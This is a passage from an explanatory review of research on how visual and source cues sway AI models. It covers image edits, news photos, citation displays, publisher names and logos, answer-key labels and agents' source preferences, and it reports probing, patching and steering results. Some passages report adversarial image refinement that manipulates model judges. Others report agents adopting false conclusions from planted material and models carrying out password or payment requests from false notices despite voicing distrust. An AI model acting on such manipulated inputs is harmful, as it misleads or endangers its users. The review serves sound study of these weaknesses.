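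People also preferred the edited pictures. In a test with 154 participants, they chose the originals about 30% of the time and the fully refined versions 62% to 68% of the time. But they hardly distinguished between the refinement methods, whereas the models did. In a comparison of the final pictures from all three methods, GPT-5.2 chose those from one method 67% of the time and those from another 21%, while people chose them 52% and 51% of the time respectively. Refining pictures against one model's judgements apparently produced features that appealed to other models but made little difference to people, although the human sample was too small to detect a slight preference.

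As a defence, Cherep and colleagues had an image editor even out the irrelevant differences between two pictures before a model compared them. Three passes reduced the advantage of the refined pictures more than one pass did, but didn't remove it. After the editing, the models' choices also depended more on the order of the pictures.

### Photographs and the sharing of news

In *Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models*, Plebe, Douglas and colleagues (2026) tested whether a picture makes a model more likely to share a news story. They collected 500 political news items from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, half true and half false, each with an image. Most were from after mid-2024, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training.

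The models received each item in two forms, as text and with its image. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely a social media user would be to share it, and the researchers converted the ratings into yes or no. The user had one of 24 profiles, such as an extravert or an older Republican, or no profile. The models rated every combination ten times.

The table shows how much the share of "yes" answers rose when the item came with its image. These are relative increases, so a rise from 20% to 22% counts as 10%.

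| Model | False news | True news |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 21.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1% | 6.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 8.3% | 2.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| All four | 14.5% | 5.3% |

The contrast between false and true news is partly a result of using relative increases. The models were less likely to share false news to begin with, so the same number of extra "yes" answers produces a larger relative increase. In the researchers' statistical model, which uses percentage points, the rise for false news was only 2.5 points larger than for true news. For Claude 3 Haiku, the difference disappeared. Even with images, the models were more likely to share true items than false ones.

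To test whether adding any image would produce the increase, Plebe and colleagues paired the text with a blank image. The models shared the stories about as often as with text alone, so the content of the pictures must have mattered. But some of the pictures may have contained real evidence about the story, and the study had no condition with unrelated photographs. The prompt also told the models to look for elements in the image that supported the message, which could have made the stories seem more convincing.

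The role-play is a larger limitation. Models often refused when asked directly whether they would share controversial stories, so the final prompts asked what a fictional user would do. A model could answer "yes" because it accepts the story, or because it predicts that such a user would share it. If people really do share posts with pictures more often, a model that predicts this correctly hasn't been misled. Plebe and colleagues had no human data to check whether the sharing rates for each profile were realistic.

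Models may also overestimate how much a picture influences people. *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?* (Park and Kim, 2025) tested models on 562 picture-message pairs that human raters had clearly judged persuasive or unpersuasive. GPT-5 and three other models recognised nearly all of the persuasive pictures but also called many of the unpersuasive ones persuasive. If the models in the sharing study did the same, some of the increase may come from predicting the user poorly.

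The sharing study shows that pictures changed the models' predictions about sharing, but it leaves open whether the models considered the stories more likely to be true. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody has repeated the experiment with frontier models of late 2026. A better test of belief would ask each model how likely a story is to be true when it appears with its own picture, with an unrelated picture and with no picture.

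### Answers that look well sourced

Source labels and footnotes can also make text look reliable. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested how these features affect AI judges, which are models that developers often use to compare the answers of other AI systems. The researchers wrote 200 pairs of answers to general-knowledge questions. Both answers in each pair had the same substance, but one also displayed source titles, citation markers and similar features. The judge could choose either answer or declare a tie, and a tie was correct.

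GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9%, and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Extra length didn't explain the preference. Adding only source labels had one of the strongest effects, while adding only the evidence text had a weaker effect. Such labels are as easy to add to a fabricated document as to an honest one.

When the answer with citations was obviously wrong and the plain one was right, the judges still picked the right answer at least 93% of the time. So the citations mostly swayed judges when they had little reason to prefer either answer on substance, much as highlighting influenced GPT-6 Luna when either permission would complete the task.

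Telling the judges to ignore citations removed the preference but also made them more likely to miss the better answer. Zhao, Wang and Chen also used 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but the plain one gave more complete support. Under an instruction to put correctness first, Claude chose the better answer 71.5% of the time and called most of the rest ties. Under the strictest instruction, GPT-5.5 chose the better answer only 2% of the time, down from 100% with an ordinary prompt. The strictest instruction was a stress test that pushed the judges towards ties, so developers are unlikely to use it in this form.

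A two-step method worked better. The first request rewrote each answer as a record of its conclusion, reasoning and missing support, leaving out the citation display, and the second compared the records. Each judge then chose the better answer at least 96.5% of the time, though for GPT-5.5 this cost more than five times as much as a single comparison.

These judges received text, so the experiment doesn't show how they would treat footnotes or a reference list in a screenshot. But the models are newer than those in the photograph study, and they assessed quality, which is closer to belief than clicking is.

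### How people respond to design and photographs

Some of the features that attracted the web agents also attract people. *Grounding GUI Design in Computational Psychology* (2026) lists colour, orientation, shape and size among the features that make something stand out on a screen. Yu and colleagues note that people, like the agents, favour items near the top of a page and tend to overlook sidebars. Researchers can measure human attention by tracking eye movements, but VAF used only the agents' clicks and written reasoning. Similar clicks don't show that people and models process the page in the same way.

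Research on how photographs affect people has measured belief directly. In experiments that Plebe and colleagues review, people were more likely to judge a statement true when a photograph accompanied it, an effect psychologists call "truthiness". A 2012 paper by Newman, Garry and colleagues, which *MMMMM* (2026) cites, was about "non-probative" photographs, which don't help establish whether the claim is true. People also found false claims about science more credible as text inside an image than as plain text.

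Plebe and colleagues estimate these human effects at about 0.25 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 is the maximum. The effect in their four models was 0.20. They describe the ranges as comparable and conclude that the models have a human-like bias. But the human studies measured whether people thought a claim was true or credible, while the model study measured predicted sharing, so the similar numbers are weak evidence that the bias is the same.

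People also judge a source by its design. In *Quantifying Visualization Vibes*, Morgenstern, Fox and colleagues (2025) showed people charts with placeholders instead of text. Participants still inferred what kind of person or organisation had made the charts, and the surveys suggest that such inferences can affect trust. These inferences can be reasonable because publishers have recognisable styles, but anyone can copy a style. Liao and Cao found a similar but limited effect in models, which rated a broadsheet-style page as more credible than a tabloid-style one, though layout didn't outweigh the evidence in the article.

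## Publisher names and logos as signs of credibility

Unlike a bright background, a publisher's name can be evidence that a news story is accurate, because news outlets differ in how carefully they check their stories. Anything that indicates who published a page, such as a masthead, logo or web domain, is a source cue. These cues become a problem when they outweigh the evidence in the article.

Liao and Cao's July 2026 study, introduced in the first section, is the most detailed test of source cues in images. They measured how much a publisher's name changes a model's answer, compared that effect with the effect of the article's sourcing quality, and looked for the cause inside the model.

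### Scores for eight outlets

Liao and Cao wrote six short, neutral articles on non-political subjects and rendered them under the names of eight real outlets. They classed four outlets as high in credibility (the New York Times, Reuters, the Guardian and the BBC) and four as low (the Daily Mail, the Daily Mirror, the Sun and the National Enquirer). They also varied the top of the page in four ways:

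- a generic masthead without a logo;
- the logo of an invented publisher;
- a real outlet's name in plain type;
- a real outlet's logo.

For each image, they asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B their yes-or-no question about whether it was a credible, trustworthy news source. The scores are again log-odds, and positive ones lean towards "yes". The last column of the table gives each outlet's rating for factual reporting from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, where lower is better.

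| Outlet | Name in plain type | Real logo | Media Bias/Fact Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | +6.32 | +4.76 | 1.4 |
| Reuters | +5.80 | +6.00 | 0.0 |
| The Guardian | +4.42 | +4.63 | 1.8 |
| BBC | +3.91 | +5.92 | 2.1 |
| Daily Mail | +1.48 | −0.12 | 7.1 |
| Daily Mirror | +1.06 | +0.94 | 6.0 |
| The Sun | −0.66 | −0.67 | 5.0 |
| National Enquirer | −4.59 | −1.08 | 8.0 |

With publisher names in plain type, the scores spanned 10.91 log-odds. The share of "yes" answers for the same articles was about 99.8% under the New York Times name and 1% under the National Enquirer name.

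The model's ranking agrees well with the ratings (rank correlation 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). But most of this agreement comes from separating the four trusted outlets from the four tabloids. If a model ranked all the trusted outlets above the tabloids and ordered each group at random, the correlation would average 0.76. Within the tabloids, the model ranked the Mail above the Mirror and the Mirror above the Sun, which is the reverse of the ratings. The model may therefore have learned which outlets are tabloids but little about which tabloids are more accurate.

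Liao and Cao also varied the layout, always giving the four trusted outlets a broadsheet layout and the other four a tabloid layout. With no publisher shown, the broadsheet page scored +0.41 and the tabloid page −0.58, so layout may account for about one log-odds unit of the difference between the groups. It can't explain most of the range, because the four outlets with the tabloid layout still differed by 6.07.

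### Is a logo more than a name?

Liao and Cao argue that the model responds separately to an outlet's name and its logo. In their main example, the broadsheet page scored +0.41 without a publisher, +3.91 with "BBC" in plain type and +5.82 with the BBC's logo. They attribute 3.50 of the increase to the name and 1.91 to the logo image, and call the two effects additive. However, they calculated the second figure by subtracting the first from the total increase, so the two would add up to the total regardless of the logo's effect.

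For the other outlets, logos didn't consistently add to the effect of the name. The New York Times scored 1.56 lower with its logo than with its name in plain type, and the National Enquirer scored 3.51 higher. If logos added to the effect of the name, they should raise the scores of trusted outlets and lower those of tabloids. For four of the eight outlets, the difference between logo and plain type was less than 0.25.

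A simpler explanation is that many news logos spell out the outlet's name, and the model reads it. The New York Times and the Daily Mail print their names in ornate blackletter, which may be harder to read than plain type. If the model sometimes failed to recognise a name, the score should move towards that of a page without a publisher, as it did for the New York Times, the Daily Mail and the National Enquirer. The BBC's score moved the other way, perhaps because its three letters are easier to recognise in their usual white-on-black blocks.

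Models can connect logos with names even when the logos contain no letters, so these logos are a weaker test than they seem. *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models reported text in logos that consisted only of a symbol. OpenAI's o3 avoided this error for 47.3% of the logos, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 45.7%, Qwen3-VL-235B for 44.4% and LLaVA-1.6-13B for 33.9%. When shown the McDonald's arches without letters, models often answered "McDonald's" and claimed that the word was visible. Telling them to extract only visible text didn't solve the problem.

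In LLaVA, Li and colleagues traced many of these errors to the projector, the network that connects the vision encoder to the language model. They identified the 32 positions in each token's list of numbers that best predicted the error. Setting those positions to zero reduced the error rate by 29.6 percentage points and lowered accuracy on logos with real text by 3.2 points. Setting 32 random positions to zero had almost no effect. The paper is inconsistent about whether its most difficult logos contain text, so its sorting of the other logos may also be imperfect. Still, the results suggest that a symbol can affect a credibility judgement by leading the model to the publisher's name, even when the name isn't printed.

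### Weighing the outlet against the evidence

Liao and Cao compared the outlet's effect with the article's, using the well-sourced and badly sourced versions described in the first section. The table shows the average credibility scores.

| | Well-sourced article | Badly sourced article |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted outlet | +4.87 | +1.58 |
| Tabloid | −1.00 | −4.21 |

When the outlet's reputation and the quality of the sourcing conflicted, the outlet had more influence on the score. Badly sourced articles from trusted outlets scored 2.58 higher than well-sourced articles from tabloids.

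The outlet affected scores more than the sourcing did. Articles from trusted outlets averaged 3.225 (from scores of 4.87 and 1.58) and tabloid articles averaged −2.605 (from −1.00 and −4.21), a difference of 5.83. Well-sourced articles averaged 1.935 and badly sourced ones −1.315, a difference of 3.25.

Liao and Cao express the same comparison as a regression, a formula that predicts the score from the outlet and the evidence:

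score = β_0 + β_outlet × outlet + β_evidence × evidence

Here "outlet" is +1 for a trusted outlet and −1 for a tabloid, and "evidence" is +1 for good sourcing and −1 for bad. Because +1 and −1 are two units apart, each weight is half the corresponding difference. This gives β_outlet = 2.92 and β_evidence = 1.62. The Source-Override Index (SOI) is the ratio of the two, without regard to sign:

SOI = |β_cue| ÷ |β_evidence| = 5.83 ÷ 3.25 = 1.79

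An SOI above 1 means the cue changes the score more than the evidence does. The 95% confidence interval here is 1.41 to 2.36.

Better sourcing raised the score about equally for trusted outlets (by 3.29) and tabloids (by 3.21), so the evidence still affected the model's scores when the outlet was trusted. The tabloids started too low for good sourcing to bring their average above zero.

The SOI also depends on which outlets and articles the researchers chose. Judging by the neutral articles, leaving out the National Enquirer would have reduced the outlet difference from 5.8 to about 4.5 and the SOI from 1.79 to about 1.4. A stronger contrast in the evidence would reduce the SOI further. Neither version of an article contained an impossible claim or contradicted itself, so the SOI doesn't mean that a trusted name would make an obviously false story seem credible.

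Because the SOI is a ratio, it can also be high when a model barely responds to either factor. For example, if the outlet changed a model's score by 0.2 and the evidence changed it by 0.1, the SOI would be 2, higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

### Five cues and seven models

CueTrust, the benchmark in the same paper, repeats the two-by-two test with other cues and models. For cues other than the publisher's name, the page has a generic masthead. The domain test puts nytimes.com or infowars.com in a browser's address bar. The author test names the journalist Bob Woodward or "a contributor" in the byline. The layout test compares a broadsheet page with a social media page showing a verified badge and like and share counts. The authority test adds a sentence citing either a named expert who reviewed public records or an anonymous "person familiar with the matter". The table shows the SOI for each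 cue, with values above 1 in bold.

| Model | Publisher | Domain | Layout | Authority | Author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | **3.44** | **1.93** | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | **1.79** | **1.49** | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| InternVL3-2B | **1.27** | 0.24 | **1.12** | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| InternVL3-8B | **1.64** | **1.33** | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| InternVL3-14B | **1.34** | **3.13** | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
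| LLaVA-OV-7B | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The publisher's name outweighed the evidence in five of the seven models, and the domain did in four. Liao and Cao conclude that the models respond to the outlet's identity, however the page shows it, rather than to anything that looks authoritative.

The domain results support only part of this conclusion. The domain test used a single pair of websites, and InfoWars is a more extreme choice than any of the four tabloids. In a separate test of names, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored InfoWars at −11.1, more than 17 log-odds below the New York Times. If the form of the cue didn't matter, the domain test should have produced a much larger SOI than the publisher test. This model's SOI was slightly smaller in the domain test, so an address bar is probably a weaker cue than a masthead.

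The low scores for authors and quoted experts are also hard to interpret. Liao and Cao asked whether the page was a credible news source, and a famous byline is weak evidence about the outlet as a whole. The authority test also adds a named or anonymous source to articles that already differ in whether they name their sources, so the added sentence may change little.

Layout is the least convincing of the paper's "clean negative controls", which are cues that should have no effect. Its SOI of 1.12 in InternVL3-2B wasn't statistically significant, but the layout test used only six articles, so even a large effect could have missed significance. In LLaVA-OV-7B, layout had a significant effect (p = 0.003), slightly larger than that of the publisher's name. Liao and Cao acknowledge that layout matters more in small models.

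Their early experiments with Qwen2.5-VL-7B also found that layout affected credibility scores. With neutral articles and a generic masthead, the broadsheet page scored +0.76, the social media card +0.38 and the tabloid page 0.00. The social media card scored 2.22 log-odds lower as an image than as equivalent text, even though its image scored higher than the tabloid page's. The two newspaper layouts scored about the same in both forms.

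In 18 further images, a written source label contradicted the layout. The model followed the layout in all six images with a broadsheet layout, but in only two of the 12 with a tabloid or social media layout. Liao and Cao interpret this as an authoritative layout overriding the label. The model may instead have tended to accept whichever cue was more favourable, which would account for 16 of the 18 answers.

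Liao and Cao also report that the credibility prior grows stronger with model size. The range of scores across the eight outlets increased from 2.17 in InternVL3-2B to 12.89 in InternVL3-14B, and from 3.87 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B to 10.90 in the 7B model. But they warn that raw scores aren't comparable between models, so they use the SOI. On that measure, the publisher's name had about the same relative weight in the smallest and largest InternVL3 models, and less weight in the larger Qwen model than in the smaller one. The larger models apparently also responded more strongly to the evidence.

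Liao and Cao left an eighth model, Gemma-3-4B, out of the size comparison because it didn't work in the compressed format they used for the others and because its ranking of the outlets was "scrambled". Excluding a model because it ranks outlets differently makes the effect look more general than it is.

### A question about the source

The largest doubt about the study, raised in the first section, is that its question is about the news source, not the story. To show that a publisher's name leads the model to accept the article, the researchers would need to ask the model whether the article's claims are true or well supported.

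The wording of the question also had a large effect on how much the scores varied across the eight outlets. The scores had a range of 10.92 when the question asked about credibility. With four other wordings, including "reliable", "factual" and a reversed question, the range fell to between 3.30 and 4.58, depending on the wording. A reduction of that size would have brought the SOI below 1 if the effect of the evidence had stayed the same. But the evidence may also have had less effect, because a new wording can change the scale of all the scores.

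The ranking of the outlets also changed. Its correlation with the original ranking was 0.88 for "reliable" and "factual", but only about 0.5 for "trust" and the reversed question. The New York Times still came first when the question was reversed, so a general tendency to answer "yes" can't explain the results.

Scores also varied by outlet in other languages and on real news pages. When Liao and Cao translated the articles and the question but kept the outlets' names, the range was 10.99 in Spanish and 7.15 in Chinese, with almost the same ranking. They also tested screenshots of seven real news sites, where scores ran from +5.69 for the New York Times to −3.56 for the Sun. The real pages also had different stories, photographs and designs, so the names alone may not have produced the score differences.

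*Beyond Belief* (2026) tested language models with 196 false notices, such as requests for passwords or payments and announcements of changed schedules. Models sometimes carried out the harmful action even after saying they distrusted the notice. When the researchers left out the preliminary question about credibility, four models carried out the action more often, so asking the question can itself affect the result. A low credibility score, even from a better question, therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will refuse to act on a page.

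### Finding the effect inside the model

Liao and Cao also looked inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B to find where the publisher's name affects the answer. The model processes its input in 28 layers, and after each layer it has a vector of 3,584 numbers for every token. It produces its answer from the last token's vector, so the researchers focused on that vector.

A probe is a simple formula that predicts something from a model's vectors. Liao and Cao fitted one at each layer to predict the credibility score and tested each one on outlets left out of the fitting. The probe at layer 19 worked best, with an R² of 0.79. A simpler probe sorted outlets into trusted and tabloid perfectly at every layer, but the researchers rejected it as evidence because it could rely on the letters of the names. Probes could also learn random labels for the outlets with 64% accuracy on average.

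A successful probe shows that the vectors contain information about credibility, but not that the model uses this information to answer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports a related problem in three language models tested on text. The direction in the vectors that best detected truthfulness or sentiment wasn't the one that best changed the model's behaviour.

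**Activation patching.** To test whether the model uses the information, researchers can copy a vector from one run into another and see whether the answer changes. Liao and Cao ran the model on an article with the Daily Mail's name and on the same article with the National Enquirer's. They then copied the last token's vector from the Mail run into the Enquirer run, one layer at a time, and calculated how much of the difference came with it:

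transfer = (score after copying − Enquirer score) ÷ (Mail score − Enquirer score)

The transfer was close to zero up to layer 18, then rose to 0.37 at layer 19, 0.54 at layer 20 and 0.85 at layer 21. The outlets' average scores in the first table differ by 1.48 − (−4.59) = 6.07. Copying the vector at layer 20 would therefore raise the Enquirer's score to −4.59 + (0.54 × 6.07) = −1.31, which still leans towards "no". Copying it at layer 21 would raise the score to about +0.57, which leans towards "yes".

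This shows that the copied vector can change the answer. Liao and Cao say that the model forms the credibility judgement at layers 19 to 21, but they copied only the last token's vector. The model might have formed the judgement earlier, in the masthead's tokens, and passed it to the last token at layers 19 to 21.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, also points out that a successful patch doesn't show that it has found the only cause of an answer. *Position* (2026), which examines unstated assumptions in research of this kind, notes that patching relies on the measured output reflecting the property being studied. Here that output is the answer about the "news source", so the ambiguity of the question also affects the patching results.

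The researchers found a similar pattern in InternVL3-8B, where transfer also began about two-thirds of the way through the layers. They describe the two models as independently trained and architecturally distinct. But InternVL3-8B uses a language model from the Qwen2.5 series, so the similarity may come from a shared starting point.

Liao and Cao then repeated the patching for the evidence, copying vectors between well-sourced and badly sourced versions. At layers 19 to 21, the average transfer was 0.76 for the outlet and 0.75 for the evidence. They conclude that both use one shared mechanism and that the outlet outweighs the evidence because its signal is stronger. However, two separate mechanisms that reach the last token at the same layers would give the same result.

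Changing both factors in the same run would be more informative. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) explain in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that changing one component at a time usually can't show whether its effect would hold if another component also changed. The problem may be small in some cases. When they tested one well-known pair of components in GPT-2 small, an early language model, changing the first altered the second's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size.

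The 3,584 numbers in a vector have no obvious meaning individually, so Liao and Cao trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few items in a large dictionary of patterns, called features. They trained it at layer 20 with 28,672 features, of which it could use 32 at a time. One feature was active for the New York Times, Reuters and the BBC, and another for the Enquirer, the Sun and the Mirror. They found similar features in all five autoencoders they trained from different random starting points.

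This makes it less likely that the features are an accident of one training run, but it doesn't establish what they represent. In a test with only these eight outlets, a feature that recognises tabloids, or just celebrity newspapers, would look like a feature for low credibility. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, recommends testing a feature's label on difficult counterexamples. Here, those could be reliable tabloids and unreliable broadsheets.

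In steering, researchers add a feature's direction to the vectors while the model is running. Adding the low-credibility feature reduced the New York Times's score from 6.25 to 2.62, and adding the high-credibility feature raised the Enquirer's from −4.81 to −3.19. Both changes were in the expected direction, but neither was large enough to reverse the answer.

Steering is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed something and measured the result. But it doesn't prove that the model normally uses the steered direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that an edit can change an answer through a mechanism the model wouldn't otherwise use.

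Another possibility is that any sufficiently large change to the vectors would lower the score. Liao and Cao don't report a comparison with random directions, which would test this. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) reports one in a study of which of two documents a text-only Qwen model follows. Steering in one direction raised the share of answers that followed the second document from 51.5% to 74.7%, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 32.2%. Steering in a random direction left it between 51.0% and 52.3%.

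### Steering or a simple instruction

Liao and Cao also used steering to reduce the influence of trusted names. They added the low-credibility direction only when the page showed a trusted outlet. On badly sourced articles, this reduced the difference between trusted outlets and tabloids by 41%, from 5.79 to 3.44.

An instruction to weigh only the evidence in the article and ignore which outlet had published it reduced the difference by 89%.

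| | Unchanged | With steering | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly sourced article, trusted outlet | +1.58 | −0.76 | −6.67 |
| Outlet difference, badly sourced articles | 5.79 | 3.44 | 0.65 |
| Effect of better sourcing, trusted outlets | 3.29 | about 2.5 | 8.02 |

The instruction also made the model respond more to the evidence, while steering made it respond less. With the instruction, the SOI fell from 1.79 to 0.05. Adding the effect of better sourcing to the badly sourced articles' score gives about +1.35 for well-sourced articles from trusted outlets, so the model would still lean towards accepting these while firmly rejecting the badly sourced ones.

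Steering mainly made the model more sceptical of trusted outlets. The same calculation gives about +1.7 for their well-sourced articles, down from +4.87. With the strongest steering, the difference between the groups almost disappeared because the trusted outlets had fallen to about the tabloids' level. Well-sourced tabloid stories didn't benefit.

The tabloids' score stayed at −4.21 because Liao and Cao didn't steer the tabloid pages, so the unchanged score doesn't support their claim that the steering is selective. To use the method this way in a product, a developer would also need to know which pages came from trusted outlets before the model judged them.

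The direction worked on outlets that the researchers hadn't used to find it. On pages from NPR, the Associated Press, Al Jazeera and PBS NewsHour, its effect was 61% as strong as on the original trusted outlets. This is the best evidence that the direction represents more than the names of eight publishers.

A different direction might steer better. In one benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues review, researchers tried to control which language a model wrote in. A direction found by simply subtracting one average vector from another scored 84.5, while one from a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap. Steering also requires access to a model's internals, which customers of commercial services usually don't have, while anyone can add an instruction.

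### Evidence from newer models

No replication of CueTrust appears to have been published by December 2026, and nobody has run it on that year's frontier models. The closest test of newer commercial models, *GradeTrap* (Dessai, 2026), uses labels on school answers instead of publishers' names. In August, it tested Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, each one of its company's smaller models.

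Dessai wrote 60 questions about practical trade-offs, each with two defensible answers, and first found which answer each model preferred. Each model then saw an image in which a student had given the model's preferred answer and a separate card gave the other. Only the card's heading varied. Dessai instructed the models to solve each question independently and ignore any answers in the image, including an official answer key. The table shows how often they chose the card's answer on the 45 questions for which all three models had a stable preference.

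| Heading on the card | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative answer | 4.4% | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| Peer review | 2.2% | 5.2% | 14.1% |
| Teacher review | 16.3% | 5.2% | 15.6% |
| Official answer key | 31.1% | 8.9% | 34.8% |

Across the three models, changing the heading from "Alternative answer" to "Official answer key" raised the share from 5.4% to 24.9%. The words and design of the page were otherwise the same, so the heading caused the change. It affected GPT-5.6 Luna much less than the other two.

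These results also show that an instruction to ignore a cue doesn't always remove its effect. But Dessai didn't test the models without the instruction, so the instruction may still have helped a great deal. Both answers were also defensible, so little besides the instruction weighed against the official one. Liao and Cao's articles differed clearly in their sourcing, which gave the model something else to base its answer on. Their instruction might work less well on articles where the evidence is more evenly balanced.

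*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found that the form of a document made more difference than the authority of its source. The study gave misleading material to research agents, which search for documents and write reports. The agents adopted false conclusions 61.0% of the time when the source had high authority and 46.2% when it had low authority. The rate was 61.0% for material presented as a research paper and 37.5% for a social media post. A paper differs from a post in its language and structure as well as its appearance, so this isn't a direct test of visual layout. But CueTrust compared only a newspaper page with a social media page, so its low scores for layout may not apply to documents that look like scientific papers.

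Liao and Cao's question about the source leaves it uncertain whether a publisher's name affects a model's belief in the story. Researchers could test this on frontier models without access to the models' internals. They could show a model each article several times, with the same layout but different publishers' names, and compare how often it accepts a specific claim in the article.

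## When trusting a source is justified, and what forgery does to it

Someone who reads that a reservoir has reopened usually can't go and look, so they rely on the publisher. A model with only a screenshot is in a similar position. Named sources in the article don't remove the need for trust, because anyone who invents a story can also invent its sources. A model that gives more weight to the publisher's name than to the article's sourcing therefore isn't necessarily making a mistake, and Liao and Cao consider most of the credibility prior warranted.

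The case for deferring to a publisher has three premises:

- The publisher's record predicts how accurate its next story will be.
- The page really comes from that publisher.
- The reader gives the name as much weight as the record deserves, and no more.

A source's name is useful evidence when all of these conditions hold, but if any of them fails, deferring to the source can lead the reader to accept a false story or reject a true one.

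### Do models know publishers' records?

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, compared models' credibility ratings of news sites with experts' ratings. For the paper's February 2025 version, they gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta only the web domains of 7,523 sites. The models rated each site's credibility from 0 to 1, or answered −1 if they didn't know the site. The expert ratings came from a list that combines six sets of ratings, which largely agree with one another.

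On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the models' rankings correlated at 0.50 on average with the experts' ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. The models' rankings correlated much more strongly with each other (0.79), so the models probably share some of their errors. Asking a second model to confirm a publisher's reputation is therefore a weaker check than it seems.

The higher correlation of 0.88 in Liao and Cao's study came from eight outlets in two very different groups, which are easier to rank than thousands of sites of every kind.

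Larger models more often declined to rate sites they didn't know, while smaller ones made more errors. When Yang and Menczer checked 200 sites by hand, they found that five of the nine models had confused aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, with aldf.org, which belongs to the Animal Legal Defense Fund. A rating based on that mistake reflects the wrong organisation's record. All nine models also showed a liberal bias in their ratings of US outlets. Telling a model it was a Democrat or a Republican shifted its ratings towards outlets on that side. These models date from 2024, so the results may not apply to frontier models of late 2026.

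A single score for each publisher also ignores the subject of the story. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve small and mid-sized language models on pairs of text items with the same content but different sources, and found that the models take the subject into account. They chose papers attributed to NEJM, a medical journal, 96% of the time when the subject was health, but only 19% when it was computer vision. When choosing products, they picked the electronics retailer BestBuy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries.

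Some choices made less sense. For papers on computational linguistics, the models ranked *Symmetry*, a journal of physics and mathematics, above WMT, a conference on machine translation.

Khan and colleagues also replaced the sources' names with credentials, such as follower count or founding year. GPT-4.1-mini seemed to favour sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but favoured those with more when choosing between stories. Models also treated a source's age in years differently from its founding date, although the two give the same information. Follower counts measure popularity rather than accuracy, so a model could reasonably ignore them. Using them in opposite ways is harder to defend, as is changing a judgement because of how the age is written.

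When a model doesn't know a publisher, it can still use the type of source to decide how much to trust it. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open language models conflicting claims about fictional people, buildings and products, and attributed each claim to an invented source. Eleven of the models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users.

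Trusting the more credible source is a sensible default, but the researchers could reverse this preference by repeating the less credible source's claim. Repetition is good evidence only if several people reached the same conclusion independently, and one person can post the same claim from ten accounts.

### Choosing the name over the better item

When two stories have the same content, it is sensible to choose the one from the more reputable outlet. Khan and colleagues' paired items therefore show that models have preferences, but not that those preferences lead to bad choices.

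They also tested the models on real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that shows left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles side by side. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models selected. But the researchers had no independent judgement of which article was best, so this test can't show how often a name led to a worse choice either.

In October 2026, Song, Park and colleagues compared AI agents' choices with what users had asked for (*Source Preference in the Wild*). They tested twelve agents, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on web searches for products, hotels and scientific papers. Another model, which couldn't see the sources, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers called a source "preferred" if an agent selected its items more often than equally suitable items from other sources in the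 same position on the list, and "dispreferred" if the agent selected them less often.

They then looked at pairs where one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected only one of them.

| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | Worse item selected (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Dispreferred | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Dispreferred | Preferred | 2% |

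The contrast is large, but the name may explain only part of it. The items also differed in their titles and descriptions, and an agent may have favoured a site's listings for reasons unrelated to its name. Hiding the web addresses and source names weakened the preference.

A further experiment by Song and colleagues isolated the effect of the source's name more clearly. They took pairs of equally suitable items and swapped the displayed sources without changing the descriptions. GPT-5.6 Luna selected a product 27.0 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a preferred shop than from a dispreferred one. The difference was 20.1 points for hotels and 14.1 for papers.

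A shop's name mattered more when information was missing. If a user set a maximum price and the description gave no price, an agent might choose a shop it preferred on the grounds that it was usually cheap. Adding the same acceptable price to both descriptions reduced the preference in all five models tested, by 2.8 to 28.3 points.

These preferences can arise from accurate training data. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose the better of two products, each labeled with the name of an invented shop. In one version, a particular shop had the better product 80% of the time. The models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time even when both products met the request equally well. When each shop had the better product half the time, the models showed almost no preference.

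The models had learned a real pattern in the training data. A pattern like this is useful when products are hard to judge, but it should matter less once the descriptions show which one is better. The test products were equally good, so the experiment doesn't show whether this training would make a model reject a better product.

None of these tasks involved news. It is also easier to check whether a hotel has a pool than whether a news story is true, so a news publisher's track record may deserve more weight than a travel site's.

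### How much weight does a name deserve?

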